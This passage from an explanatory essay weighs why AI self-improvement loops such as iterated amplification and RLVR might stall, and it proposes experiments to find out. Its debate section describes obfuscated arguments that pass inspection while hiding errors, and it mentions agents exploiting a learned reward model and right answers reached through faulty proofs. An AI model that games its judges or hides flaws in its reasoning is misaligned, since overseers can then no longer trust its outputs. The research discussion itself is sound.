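| Proving theorems | Axioms and rules of inference | Any proof that exists, at sufficient cost |
| Writing a program to a full specification | The specification and the programming language | Better programs, checked by running them |
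| Interpreting published experiments | The data already collected | Conclusions that nobody has drawn yet |
| Predicting how a new drug affects patients | Human biology, much of it unmeasured | Better hypotheses, but no trial results |
| Knowing what a particular person wants | That person | Guesses from what the person has already revealed |

In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues applied rule 30 four times to rows of 32 cells, hid the first few starting cells, and trained a model to predict the result one cell at a time. The model seems to have learned to try possible values for the hidden cells and rule out those that conflicted with the cells it had already seen. The program that generated the data never had to do this, so the model learned a skill that wasn't in that program. But its error never fell below one bit per hidden cell, because nothing in its input revealed those cells.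 The computation needed to reach that minimum also grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

Even when a calculation could in principle replace an observation, making the observation may take much less work. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless, and more thinking can't recover the information missing from those measurements.

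The information argument therefore implies an eventual limit on closed loops, which could be low for abilities that depend on new observations. It doesn't imply that a loop will stall on mathematics after a few rounds. Taken literally, its three premises rule out even first-round improvement, but most of the loops researchers have run did improve at first. The argument also doesn't apply directly to Christiano's original scheme, because the human brings outside knowledge to every amplification step and could run an experiment between rounds.

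### A threshold for reasoning

Another argument concerns reasoning rather than missing data. Every amplified system consists of copies of a limited reasoner. If some ideas can't be built from pieces that this reasoner understands, more copies or rounds will never produce them.

Christiano suggests that there may be a threshold of ability below which amplification would stall, while a reasoner above it could reach any ability given enough time and copies. Computing machines have a similar threshold. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily deep expressions, however long it runs, but a simple machine with an unlimited tape to write on can run any program. A more complicated machine would be faster, but it couldn't solve any problem that the simple one couldn't.

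*Towards formalizing universality*, an essay by Christiano, asks whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is beyond human understanding. The essay's definition compares a question-answering system A with another computation C. A dominates C if a person who learned both systems' estimates would always adopt A's. If A put the chance of rain at 70% and C put it at 30%, that person would settle on about 70%. Formally,

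E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates. E is the person's expectation and E_A is A's. No fixed system can dominate every computation, so A may grow with C, ideally staying only slightly more powerful. A is universal if it dominates every C in this way.

This is a demanding standard, because C might search through millions of programs and keep one that predicts well for reasons nobody understands. Christiano explains that if the program worked by deduction, the humans in HCH could check that its axioms explain the past data, then follow the deductions themselves. The problem is harder if the program simulates two people in a room atom by atom, because HCH would then have to turn facts about atoms into beliefs about the people, perhaps by searching for hypotheses that connect the two.

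Christiano didn't claim that any buildable system meets the standard, and he thought practical versions would need additional mechanisms. Safety may also conflict with universality. He expected humans to behave badly if they received arbitrarily complex inputs, so he wanted to restrict what each one sees. But a restricted human loses any know-how that depends on long inputs, which might push the system below the threshold.

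### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, made this point in 2018 by imagining agents that each work for one day. They start out knowing arithmetic and can, at most, understand algebra by evening. He asked how a large group of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives.

He granted one way the agents could make the invention. They could operate a computer by hand, each following simple instructions, and the computer could run an AI that made it. But none of them would understand what that AI was doing, so their good intentions wouldn't guide it. On this view, a group of simple agents can run any program, but iterated amplification needs the group to understand what it is doing, which is much harder. This is mainly an objection about alignment. For capability alone, a hand-operated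 AI would be enough, although the agents would still have to come up with the program.

Another of his examples, which concerns capability more directly, is a neural network that chooses somewhat better Go moves the longer it runs. One could train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, run the second network for longer, and repeat. If the first network eventually settles on a move, the whole loop settles on the same move, and there is no outside score to judge the move by. Yudkowsky concluded that amplification can only go as far as the starting system would have gone with unlimited time.

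Christiano agreed, but didn't think it was a serious limit. He expected even people with little time each to reach good enough answers eventually. The Go network also differs from his scheme because it keeps overwriting a state of fixed size, like the machine without a tape, whereas people who leave notes and consult further copies can use more memory as the problem grows. The example shows that repetition alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show how far decomposition can go.

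Yudkowsky also doubted that distillation could keep up, because imitating a system exactly can take more ability than outperforming it. A person is far more capable than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pen and paper. Christiano accepted that the copies would be imperfect and less competent, and that amplification would have to make up for the loss. If amplification adds 10% to a model's ability and copying then loses 5% of the total, each round gains 4.5%. But once the amplification gain falls to about 5.3%, the model stops improving, even though the amplified system is still better than the model.

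Christiano traced one of his disagreements with Yudkowsky to how far thinking can be split up, namely whether a group of agents can become more capable without running an AI whose aims differ from their own. He wanted to settle it by experiment, using simple tasks on which their intuitions differed. Yudkowsky had other doubts too, including whether imperfect copies would keep the good intentions of the people they imitate.

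### Self-knowledge as a threshold

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) take their threshold from the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that build other machines. He argued that below a certain number of parts, a machine can only build machines simpler than itself. Above that number, it can build machines at least as complex as itself, and the process can become explosive.

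Zhang and colleagues propose that self-improving models face a similar threshold, which they call introspection. To cross it, a system must be able to simulate and modify an adequate description of its own workings. They use a standard theorem about self-referring programs to show that such systems can exist. They also prove that no general method can decide whether a given modification is an improvement.

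These results concern systems that redesign themselves without outside help. Iterated amplification leaves the redesign to an ordinary training procedure, and AlphaGo Zero became superhuman without examining its own network. The undecidability result rules out a test that works for every possible modification, but a developer can still measure whether a new model solves more problems than the old one. Zhang and colleagues call introspection a candidate necessary condition, and say that their view that current models lack it is an assessment of the architecture and doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

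Of the in-principle arguments, threshold arguments most naturally explain a plateau after a few rounds. If small models are below the threshold, their loops should stall early, while the same loops might keep going with a stronger starting model. Some results fit this pattern. For example, only the largest models that Song and colleagues tested gained much from judging their own sudoku solutions. But a threshold for sudoku needn't be a threshold for reasoning in general. And unless someone can say in advance where the threshold lies, supporters can attribute any stall to the model being too weak.

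### Wrong arguments without a findable error

Decomposition is supposed to let people check an answer they couldn't have produced, by checking its parts. This fails if an argument can be wrong without anyone being able to find the wrong part. Researchers encountered this problem in debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. In the recursive form, debater A splits a claim into smaller claims, debater B picks one to dispute, and the debate continues on that one.

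*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the problem with an example from Barnes (2020), testing whether a number is prime. A might claim, for instance, that the product of two secret 300-digit primes is itself prime, and split this claim into 1,000 parts, each stating that a certain range contains no factor. If the ranges stop at the number's square root, exactly one of these statements is false. B may know that the number isn't prime, because fast tests can detect this without finding a factor. But B can't tell which range contains the factor, and a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If B guesses correctly, A can split that range into 1,000 smaller ones, and B has to guess again.

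Questioning A more closely won't reveal the error, because A hasn't located it. Making the judge more capable wouldn't help much either, because the computation needed to search for the factor grows so fast with the length of the number.

Iterated amplification has no opponent trying to deceive. An honest copy asked about one of these ranges would say it doesn't know. The danger comes from training that rewards arguments for passing inspection. If the judge can't tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one, both get the same reward, and distillation teaches the model to produce both.

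In prover–estimator debate, B estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false part. A must then show that one of these estimates is wrong. But if A has hidden the error so well that A can't find it either, A can't tell the false part from the true ones and doesn't know which estimate to attack. (Cryptographers call this computational indistinguishability, meaning that no feasible computation can tell two things apart.) In the example, B can give each of the 1,000 statements a probability of 99.9%. If the judge treats them as independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%, which is good reason to doubt A's claim although nobody has found the factor. If A tries the same trick one level down, the resulting error in B's estimate is at most 1/q², where q is the number of parts, or one in a million for 1,000 parts.

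The same protection can also count against true claims. If the number really is prime and A honestly presents the same 1,000 statements, B can't tell the difference, so the claim again gets only 37%. The guarantee therefore assumes stability, meaning that a true claim has some argument whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates for its parts. Primes have such arguments, because a short certificate can prove that a number is prime. It is much less clear whether scientific theories or policy recommendations do. The result is also a theorem about a protocol, and doesn't show that language models would learn to play it well.

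Obfuscation becomes a limit when problems are complex enough to hide an error and there is no direct way to check the answer. Someone who claims to have factored a number can't hide a mistake, because anyone can multiply the factors. Obfuscation gives no reason to expect a plateau after a few rounds. On tasks without a direct check, the limit might not look like a plateau, because the judge's scores could keep rising while the quality of the answers fell.

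### Schaul's conditions for open-ended learning

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks what a closed system would need to keep improving. An outside observer measures the performance of an agent in the system but can't send anything back, and the system has no other contact with the outside world. The system may contain a proof checker, so it can be closed in his sense even when some of the judgements don't come from the model.

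He gives three conditions:

- Feedback inside the system must be informative and must stay aligned with what the observer wants. An agent can correct its behaviour by using feedback, but it can't use the same feedback to correct the feedback.
- The agent's experience must keep covering everything the observer cares about. Accurate feedback can't reward a good solution that the agent never tries.
- The system needs enough memory and computation.

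If the first two conditions hold, Schaul argues, only resources limit how far the agent can improve. He imagines a system built to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. It contains the agent, the Lean proof checker, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty collection of lemmas. The agent earns a point for each new proof of a theorem or conjecture in the collection, and it can add lemmas of its own. Over time it learns to write reusable lemmas, until it can prove the hypothesis. Schaul acknowledges that choosing mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback.

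Outside such areas, he thinks no current method of training language models meets the feedback condition. Predicting the next word of human text gives reliable feedback, but that feedback doesn't match what users want and can't extend beyond the text. Human ratings match better, but they come from outside the system. A model trained to reproduce those ratings can run inside the system, but the agent can learn to exploit it. He suggests having the agent play many narrow language games, each with an easily defined score, and keeping the games that help, though something must still judge which ones do.

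Schaul's conclusion is less at odds with the information argument than it seems. Suppose the observer wants accurate predictions about an untested drug. Feedback inside the system can stay aligned with that goal only if the system already contains the trial results or a good enough simulation. So Schaul's first condition assumes the system already has the information a critic would say is missing.

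He also treats limited computation as a temporary obstacle because he assumes computing power will keep growing. That assumption matters when the computation needed for each step rises exponentially. If each step takes ten times as much computation as the last, a millionfold increase in computing power allows only six more steps.

Schaul's conditions set no fixed limit on ability, but they predict early stalls in loops that violate them. Loops that train a model to agree with its own votes violate the feedback condition, and loops whose answers become less varied violate the coverage condition. In both cases a developer could try to replace the failing part.

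### Claims of inevitable collapse

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, makes a much stronger claim, that models trained increasingly on their own output must degenerate whatever their architecture. In his model of a loop, each new model learns to match the mixture

αP + (1 − α)Q,

where P is the distribution of authentic data such as human text, Q is the current model's distribution, and α is the share of authentic data. Zenil proves that if α stays fixed above zero and the new model can match the mixture perfectly, the loop converges to P. With α = 0.1, the starting model's influence falls to about 12% after 20 rounds. His warnings concern the case in which α shrinks to zero.

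He identifies two ways such a loop can fail. The first is a loss of variety. A finite sample misses some rare answers, and a model that fits the sample exactly will never produce them again. The second is drift. Each round adds a small random error, and without authentic data nothing corrects the accumulated error. After 100 rounds, the typical drift is ten times the error of a single round. With 10% authentic data, the typical drift would never exceed about 2.3 times that error.

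How soon variety disappears depends on the size of the sample. If a model learns to match N samples of its own answers exactly, the chance that two random answers differ is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/N each round. This measure of variety halves in about five rounds with eight samples and in about 693 rounds with 1,000. If the loop starts with 1,000 samples and doubles the number every round, it loses only about 0.2% of its variety, however long it runs. Zenil's theorem assumes a fixed sample size, and it gives no reason to expect collapse after a few rounds unless the sample is very small.

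A more important assumption is that the loop trains on unselected samples. This leaves out amplification, the step that is meant to produce improvement in iterated amplification. Zenil does discuss verifiers, and accepts that AlphaZero could improve because the game gave it a perfect signal. He argues that open-ended language tasks have no such signal, and that models will exploit an imperfect one. That worry is reasonable, and the collapse of loops trained on majority votes supports it. But his theorems don't establish how good a verifier must be, so his conclusion about imperfect verifiers is based on argument and examples.

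His framework also treats authentic data as the target. A Go program that played better than every human would count as drifting away from P if P were a collection of human games. The theorems can show that a model is forgetting what people write, but a model can do that without becoming less capable.

Zenil concludes that in a closed loop "no growth in 'intelligence' is possible". Lee and colleagues' addition loop is a counterexample in a narrow domain. Their model improved because it generalised slightly beyond its training data in every round, which a model that only reproduces its samples can't do.

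Zenil recommends combining language models with symbolic methods that search for short programs to explain the data, and says that these methods escape the data processing inequality. But the inequality applies to anything computed from the data, including a program found by symbolic search. Such a search could still uncover a regularity that a neural network had missed. That would increase the usable information, as a good amplification step would.

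## How supporters and critics of iterated amplification read the evidence

AI companies now seem to improve their models' reasoning mainly through RLVR rather than through iterated amplification as Christiano described it. People who had hopes for his proposal disagree about what this means. Language models may reason too poorly for amplification to improve them much, even after training on most of what humans have written. Human reasoning may have the same weakness, in which case HCH would never have worked. Or perhaps no reasoner can reach unlimited ability just by iterating.

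What to try next depends on where the fault lies. If it lies in language models, a better model could revive the proposal. If it lies in human reasoning, the version built around a human won't work, though loops like AlphaGo Zero's still might. If it lies in reasoning itself, every such loop will eventually need something besides reasoning, such as new observations.

One view, which combines the first and last answers, is that current models have a fixable defect, but HCH would still stall wherever its humans lacked evidence, because more thinking can't supply missing measurements. Another view is that HCH would stall because of how its copies communicate. Someone who works on a problem for weeks builds up intuitions that they can't fully write down, whereas the copies in HCH pass on only text. Today's language models have a similar handicap, because they don't keep learning while they work.

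The companies' choice of method is weak evidence for any of these views. A company with an automatic checker has little reason to pay for a human in every amplification step, so it would probably choose RLVR whether or not Christiano's scheme worked.

### Whether RLVR already does the same thing

Some people reject the contrast between RLVR and iterated amplification. They think many of RLVR's gains come from having the model work something out slowly and then training it to do so faster, which is the central idea of iterated amplification.

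Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 50 and writes 2,000 tokens per attempt, so it needs 100,000 tokens on average to reach a solution. After RLVR, it succeeds half the time but writes 5,000 tokens per attempt, so the average falls to 10,000, a tenfold speedup. RLVR has distilled only the search across attempts, whereas Christiano's distillation step would also remove the reasoning within each one.

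Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, thinks most of the benefit comes from the longer attempts. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), he argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs. He estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. If he is right, RLVR has done much more for the amplification step than for distillation.

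Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly and that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning. Comparisons between released models also combine the effects of changes in the base model, the training and the test settings. A later model can be trained on long outputs to give shorter answers, so a need for long outputs that looks permanent in one generation may shrink in the next.

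Even people who accept that RLVR turns slow thinking into fast thinking may expect its gains to plateau. A model searching a huge space of possible solutions needs some sense of which paths are promising. It may learn enough from the mathematics and code on the internet to search about as well as people do, or perhaps somewhat better, but not much better than that.

### Where the improvement comes from

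*Planning in LLMs*, a post about what AlphaGo's methods could offer language models, prompted a debate about bootstrapping around the end of 2023. One commenter argued that anyone who proposes a self-improvement loop should say whether the improvement comes from new data or from computation that brings out what the model already knows implicitly. In Go these are the same thing, because the rules define every possible game and exploring another line of play produces new data. But most language is about a world that the model can't explore by thinking.

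The post suggested that a model could produce new data for its successor, citing OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper, whose version 2 produced 80% of the training data for version 3. The commenter replied that version 2 was still processing real recordings, and that if each later version learned only from text its predecessor had made up, nobody should expect version 7 to be much better.

Another participant in the same discussion of *Planning in LLMs* accepted that computation alone can bring only bounded gains, but saw no reason for the bound to be low in practice. They suggested teaching a model to recover from its own mistakes. The model would take a correct piece of reasoning, write a version containing a plausible mistake, and then try to find the mistake and recover from it. It would then judge the recovery with access to the correct version and keep good examples for training.

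This design makes judging easier than solving, because the judge can see an answer that the solver can't. But it needs a supply of correct reasoning to start from. The mistakes a model makes on purpose may also differ from those it makes without noticing, and practice on the first kind might not help much with the second.

The first commenter was not persuaded, and wrote that gains from self-distillation "always top out quickly thus far", after two or three iterations. Once a model has been trained to give only its better answers, it can no longer distinguish the best among them. The commenter thought that, outside areas such as theorem proving, the main thing missing was active selection of new data. In a game this happens automatically, because searching for a good move also selects the positions to learn from.

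Later experiments contradict the number but support much of the diagnosis. Song and colleagues' loops did lose their generation–verification gap within two or three rounds. But Lee and colleagues' addition loop improved for 60 rounds and Bailey and colleagues' theorem-proving loop for 200. Both loops kept supplying new problems of suitable difficulty. The evidence is more mixed on whether models stop recognising better answers. Qi and colleagues' small Gemma model became a better judge of puzzle solutions after a round of training on its own judgements, though the loop stalled soon afterwards.

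The commenter also sketched a loop that might work. A model builds a large tree of arguments about a question and estimates how likely each premise is to be true. It then finds the uncertain premise that matters most to the conclusion, asks a human about it, and trains on the completed tree. For example, suppose two premises are each 50% likely to be true. Settling the first would move the conclusion's probability to 80% or 20%, while settling the second would move it only to 52% or 48%, so the model should ask about the first.

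This critic's proposal is fairly close to Christiano's. Both use computation to break a question into parts, and both use human judgement where the model's is not enough. The main difference is that the human directs the work in Christiano's scheme, while in the critic's the model selects the questions for the human.

### Search and training that help each other

By January 2025, OpenAI had released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and had announced its successor, o3. This made a more hopeful account plausible, in which a model like o1 serves mainly to produce training data for the next model. When o1 reaches a correct answer, developers can remove the dead ends from its reasoning and train a successor on what remains.

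Search with a fixed model soon gives diminishing returns, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially. A successor model with better intuitions can search more promising paths, which produces better training data for the model after it. On this account, training and search each overcome the other's limits, as in AlphaGo Zero. This would answer part of the earlier criticism that language models' search at the time of use did not improve the model itself.

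The account was an outsider's guess about OpenAI's methods, with the reservation that this kind of training might raise test scores once and then stop helping unless the new skills transferred to very different tasks.

Sceptics asked where the feedback would come from. A program can test code or check a formal proof, but it can't reliably mark a book summary or a proof written in English. One suggestion was to score a summary by how well a model could reconstruct the book from it. That score might favour the wrong summaries, since a list of names and dates might help with reconstruction more than a good account of the story. Correct final answers can also hide bad reasoning. One sceptic said that o1 had reached the right answer with a faulty proof on nearly every problem from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. Training a successor on those proofs could make it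 better at finding answers without improving its ability to prove them.

### Ord's case for a long climb

In a February 2025 Forethought essay, Ord described iterated amplification as a possible route to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to improve AI systems. He first argues that a developer who uses a thousand times more computation to answer a user's question must do so again for every question. If the developer instead uses the extra computation during training and can distil the result, it is needed only once, and each later answer still takes little computation.

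He cites AlphaGo Zero as evidence that such a loop can run for a long time. The program played 29 million games in 40 days, in about 1,160 rounds of 25,000 games each. Most of the language-model loops that people cite as evidence of plateaus ran for two to 15 rounds.

AlphaGo Zero stopped improving when its network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the moves that search would choose. At that point, the network alone had an Elo rating of only 3,055, roughly that of a human professional and far below the program's 5,185 with search. Search, the amplification step, still produced much better moves than the network did, but the network could not learn them. Song and colleagues' loops plateaued for a different reason, which was that the models could no longer find better answers to learn from by judging their own outputs. A larger network might have helped AlphaGo Zero, while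 Song and colleagues' models needed a better judge.

Besides a quick plateau, Ord listed several ways the method could fail with language models. Each new model might need many more parameters than the last. The rounds might take too long, or the loop might need too many of them. Developers might need years of engineering to get the method to work.

In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord said the procedure had "maybe" a 10% chance of working exactly as he had described it. He saw a substantial possibility that something similar could work, but he also said that a language-model loop might stall at the first step instead of the thousandth.

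Even a successful loop might improve only a narrow range of skills. Ord pointed out that nobody can send a regulator 10,000 versions of an email to see which is most persuasive, so there would be no clear signal to train on. Reinforcement learning also has a poor record of transferring skills between tasks. DeepMind's early Atari system, for example, trained a separate agent for each of about 50 video games. A loop's gains in mathematics could therefore compound for many rounds without making the model much better at anything else.

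Ord returned to self-improvement in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026. He thought an explosion in AI capabilities was unlikely but credible. He said most people expect progress to flatten off eventually, so the question is whether it will speed up first. He mentioned an estimate by his colleague Tom Davidson that AI might make about five years of progress in one year before starting to plateau. A plateau after that much progress would be very different from one after two rounds on a mathematics test.

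His doubts concerned research more than distillation. He argued that automating programming would not be enough, because AI research also requires people to decide which problems matter and to invent new approaches. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of the interview, adds that recent leaps are concentrated in tasks where a model can try repeatedly and check the result. An AI learning to run a café profitably this way might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

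These later remarks are about companies in which thousands of researchers work with AI systems, so they don't update his 10% estimate, which concerned a specific training procedure. A company could keep making progress after that procedure stalled, because its researchers could invent another.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects AI systems to play a central role in building their successors, but he doesn't expect this to cause runaway growth. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop, gains that grow with each generation, and no loss of efficiency over time. He expects friction to undermine these conditions and make progress look more linear than exponential.

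One source of friction is that AI agents do well at improving a single measure, such as a model's average prediction error, but building a leading model means balancing many measures at once. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. He compares the current excitement to the enthusiasm for AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design. AutoML was popular during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed how he worked.

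Adding more agents also brings diminishing returns. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer architecture. If a share p of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest can't, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 90% of the research can be divided among agents, ten agents make it 5.3 times faster, 100 make it 9.2 times faster, and 10,000 almost ten times faster. Lambert adds that similar agents tend to find similar solutions, and that a few researchers' intuition and the time experiments take will remain bottlenecks. He also mentions disputes over who gets computing power, but thinks they have only a small effect on the pace.

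A reader of Interconnects objected that new models can generate a nearly endless supply of useful mathematical data, which would offset the growing complexity. Bailey and colleagues' results support only part of this. Their problem-writer could produce many theorems, but the solver learned less from those written without guidance.

Lambert's argument is about research at AI companies, and it only partly applies to iterated amplification. His point about similar agents applies because Christiano's amplification step also relies on copies that share the same blind spots. But iterated amplification doesn't need each gain to be larger than the last. A model that starts at 100 on some open-ended scale of ability and gains 5 points per round reaches 600 after 100 rounds. Linear progress of this kind would still be successful bootstrapping, though it would disappoint someone who expected an explosion.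 Lambert's friction threatens iterated amplification only if it makes the gains fade towards zero.

### Why frontier progress settles little

Supporters sometimes point out that the best models keep improving, which seems to show that plateaus in small loops don't matter. But companies add new data, tasks, computing power and human ideas between releases, so models can improve steadily even if the loops stall every time.

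Steady gains in published scores are not enough to tell whether a self-improvement loop has stalled. Suppose a company trains three base models that score 50, 60 and 70 on a test. A loop adds 10 points to each and then stalls, and the company releases models that score 60, 70 and 80. It could have published the same scores by starting with only the first model and running a loop that added 10 points before each release without stalling. Slow progress would be equally hard to interpret, because a company might stop a working loop to use its computing power elsewhere.

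The sources of improvement also affect one another. Willison (2026) describes a chart, apparently from OpenAI, of daily spending on AI per researcher. Spending rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, climbing steeply from late July. His best guess was that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model led researchers to use much more computation. Any resulting progress would depend on the model, the computation and the researchers, and a benchmark score would not show how much each contributed.

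The same problem appears in projects small enough for outsiders to inspect. rStar-Math, a four-round loop for small mathematics models, used data from a much larger DeepSeek model in the first round. It ran all four rounds on only one of its own models, then trained three others on that model's final solutions. The improvement in those three is therefore evidence that distillation works, but not that each could have bootstrapped itself.

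Companies may also keep the most informative results private. Ord warned in the Forethought essay that a company could greatly improve a model inside its training process without outsiders knowing. They would not see the intermediate models or the rounds in which progress stopped.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about definitions

Some of the disagreement comes from people using "iterated amplification" for different things.

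| System | Some form of amplification and distillation | Decomposition guided by a human | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Yes | No | Yes |
| RLVR with an exact checker | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | No | No |
| Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiments | Yes | Yes, with a program in the human's place | No |
| AI-assisted research at a company | Only in part | No | No |

Someone who uses the term "iterated amplification" broadly can count AlphaGo Zero and RLVR as successes for it. Someone who reserves the term for Christiano's original scheme will say that neither tests it. A critic who is thinking of closed loops will count only systems like R-Zero as evidence, and those have done worst. All three could agree about every published curve and still disagree about whether iterated amplification has failed.

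Even if everyone used the same definition, people would still disagree about whether a model's ability to recognise good answers can keep up with its ability to produce them, whether skills learned on checkable problems transfer to tasks without a checker, and whether help from additional copies fades as the model improves. Ord's low odds and Lambert's expectation of linear progress are predictions about AI development, so future results could prove either wrong.

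In the argument-tree proposal, a critic could say that the improvement came from the person answering the questions, while a supporter could say that a human was always part of the plan. Whether human help disqualifies the loop is a matter of definition, but the two sides could also disagree about how much help the loop needs, which is a factual question. If 100 human answers let a model solve 10,000 new problems, the loop has multiplied the human's contribution, but if every new problem requires another human answer, the loop is just an expensive way to collect training data.

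## Experiments that could separate the explanations

One more stalled loop would change few minds, because people on both sides already expect most loops to stall. As an illustration, suppose someone gives a deep limit, one that no replacement of parts would remove, a probability of 0.3. If the limit exists, a plateau is certain. If the causes are replaceable, an ordinary loop still plateaus 90% of the time, because it still has the weak parts. After seeing a plateau, the probability of a deep limit should be

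0.3 × 1.0 / (0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.32.

Ten independent plateaus would raise it to 0.55, but published loops are not independent. Many use the same kinds of tasks, amplification and checking, so much of the evidence from each new plateau repeats earlier evidence.

A loop with renewed tasks, strong amplification and exact checking would be more informative. Suppose, again as an illustration, that it would stall with probability 0.95 if there is a deep limit and 0.2 if there is not. A stall would then raise the probability of a deep limit from 0.3, again the starting value, to 0.67, and continued improvement would lower it to 0.03.

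The size of the update depends heavily on the 0.2. If ordinary engineering problems gave even this loop a 60% chance of stalling, a stall would raise the probability only from 0.3 to 0.40. A convincing experiment therefore has to rule out as many ordinary causes of failure as it can.

### Replacing one part of a stalled loop

The experiment that needs the fewest resources starts from a loop that has already stalled. Researchers continue one copy unchanged and replace a single part in each of four others. One of these copies gets a larger base model, which starts from a higher score, so they restart the loop for that copy and compare how long it keeps improving rather than its scores.

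| Cause of the stall | New tasks | Stronger amplification | Exact verifier | Larger base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used-up tasks | Progress resumes | A few more hard problems become learnable, then it stalls | Little change | Higher scores, then a stall on the same tasks |
| Weak amplification | Little change | Progress resumes | Helps only if poor selection was the weakness | Helps if the larger model gains more from the same step |
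| Unreliable verifier | Little change, or a faster collapse | Little change, or more confident errors | Progress resumes | Helps if the larger model judges better |
| Base model too weak | Little change | Little change | Little change | Progress continues for longer |
| Deep limit | A brief gain at most | A brief gain at most | A brief gain at most | A higher plateau |

A deep limit allows brief gains, so one good round after a replacement does not rule it out. The exact-checker round that restarted progress on logic puzzles does not rule it out either, because nobody continued the loop afterwards. Each copy should run for at least five more rounds.

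The researchers also need a rule for deciding when the loop has stalled. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) divides each improvement by the amount of data added, smooths the results, and declares a plateau when every recent value falls below a threshold. It then tests the same ability in finer detail and, if necessary, moves to harder problems and related tasks, because a flat score may only mean that the test can no longer detect improvement. Learnable information gain could give an earlier warning.

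The unchanged copy shows whether the loop would have recovered by itself. Some loops accept a new version only if it beats the current one on a validation set. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) points out that rejected versions leave the score unchanged, so a flat curve doesn't show how good they were. An apparent plateau may end when a later version passes.

Replacing parts of a loop after it stalls can still fail to reveal the cause. New tasks may not help a model that has stopped giving varied answers, even though they would have prevented the stall if used from the start. If two parts are both too weak, replacing only one may also have no effect. To find such cases, experimenters need to run loops that start with different combinations of parts.

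### Eight loops

Theorem proving in Lean would suit such an experiment because proofs split naturally into lemmas and a program can check them exactly. The experiment would have three parts, each with a weaker and a stronger version.

| Part | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set of theorems | The same set, plus new theorems in every round |
| Amplification | Eight attempts at the whole proof | Splitting the theorem into lemmas and searching for a proof of each |
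| Checking | The model judges its own proofs | Lean checks them |

The combinations make eight loops. Running each loop with five random seeds, for at least ten rounds per seed, takes at least 8 × 5 × 10 = 400 rounds.

The self-judged loops must not use Lean anywhere in training. If a loop could use Lean to choose theorems of the right difficulty, or to learn what remains to be proved after each step, it would still be getting exact information, and the experiment would underestimate the value of an exact checker. Lean should still mark the final tests for all eight loops.

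Every loop gets the same amount of computation, including computation used for judging, failed attempts and writing new theorems. If splitting a theorem takes five times as much computation as attempting it whole, the loop that splits theorems can work on only a fifth as many. Plotting the scores against both rounds and computation would show whether a loop stalled or just had less data.

The test theorems should be harder than the training theorems and should never appear in the loops. The base model should attempt each test theorem thousands of times, to estimate which ones it could already prove. If the base model overtakes the trained model as both get more attempts per theorem, the loop has mostly made the model more likely to find proofs it could already find.

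Before the first run, the researchers should state which results would favour each explanation.

| Explanation | Loops that should still improve in rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|
| Fixed tasks cause the stall | The four with new tasks |
| Weak amplification causes it | The four with lemmas and search |
| Unreliable checking causes it | The four with Lean's checks |
| Two weak parts each cause it | The two with both parts strengthened |
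| All three weak parts each cause it | The one with all three strengthened |
| Deep limit, or a base model that is too weak | None |

If all eight loops stall, the researchers can repeat the weakest and strongest ones with a larger base model, which takes another 100 rounds. If the strongest loop then keeps improving, the first base model was probably too weak.

The experiments also need a definition of "still improving" that is set in advance, and a test large enough to detect it. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) describes a loop for repairing structured workflows that would continue only if a new model solved at least four more test cases than the last. The loop stopped when the third trained model solved 35 of 48 cases, up from 33 for the second. A difference of two cases is too small to distinguish a plateau from slow progress.

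### When one part depends on another

Parts interact when improving one changes how much another helps. In this illustration, the figures are points gained over ten rounds.

| | Self-judged | Exact checking |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks | 4 | 10 |
| New tasks | 5 | 20 |

Exact checking adds 6 points with fixed tasks and 15 with new ones, so the interaction is 9 points. Someone who tested the two improvements separately would find that new tasks add 1 point and exact checking adds 6, and would expect the combined loop to reach 11. It reaches 20, because new tasks are much more useful when the loop can mark its answers reliably.

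*Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such interactions. It models a search in which a language model proposes changes and a noisy verifier decides which to keep. To a first approximation, average quality levels off at

μ₀ + β·σ₀².

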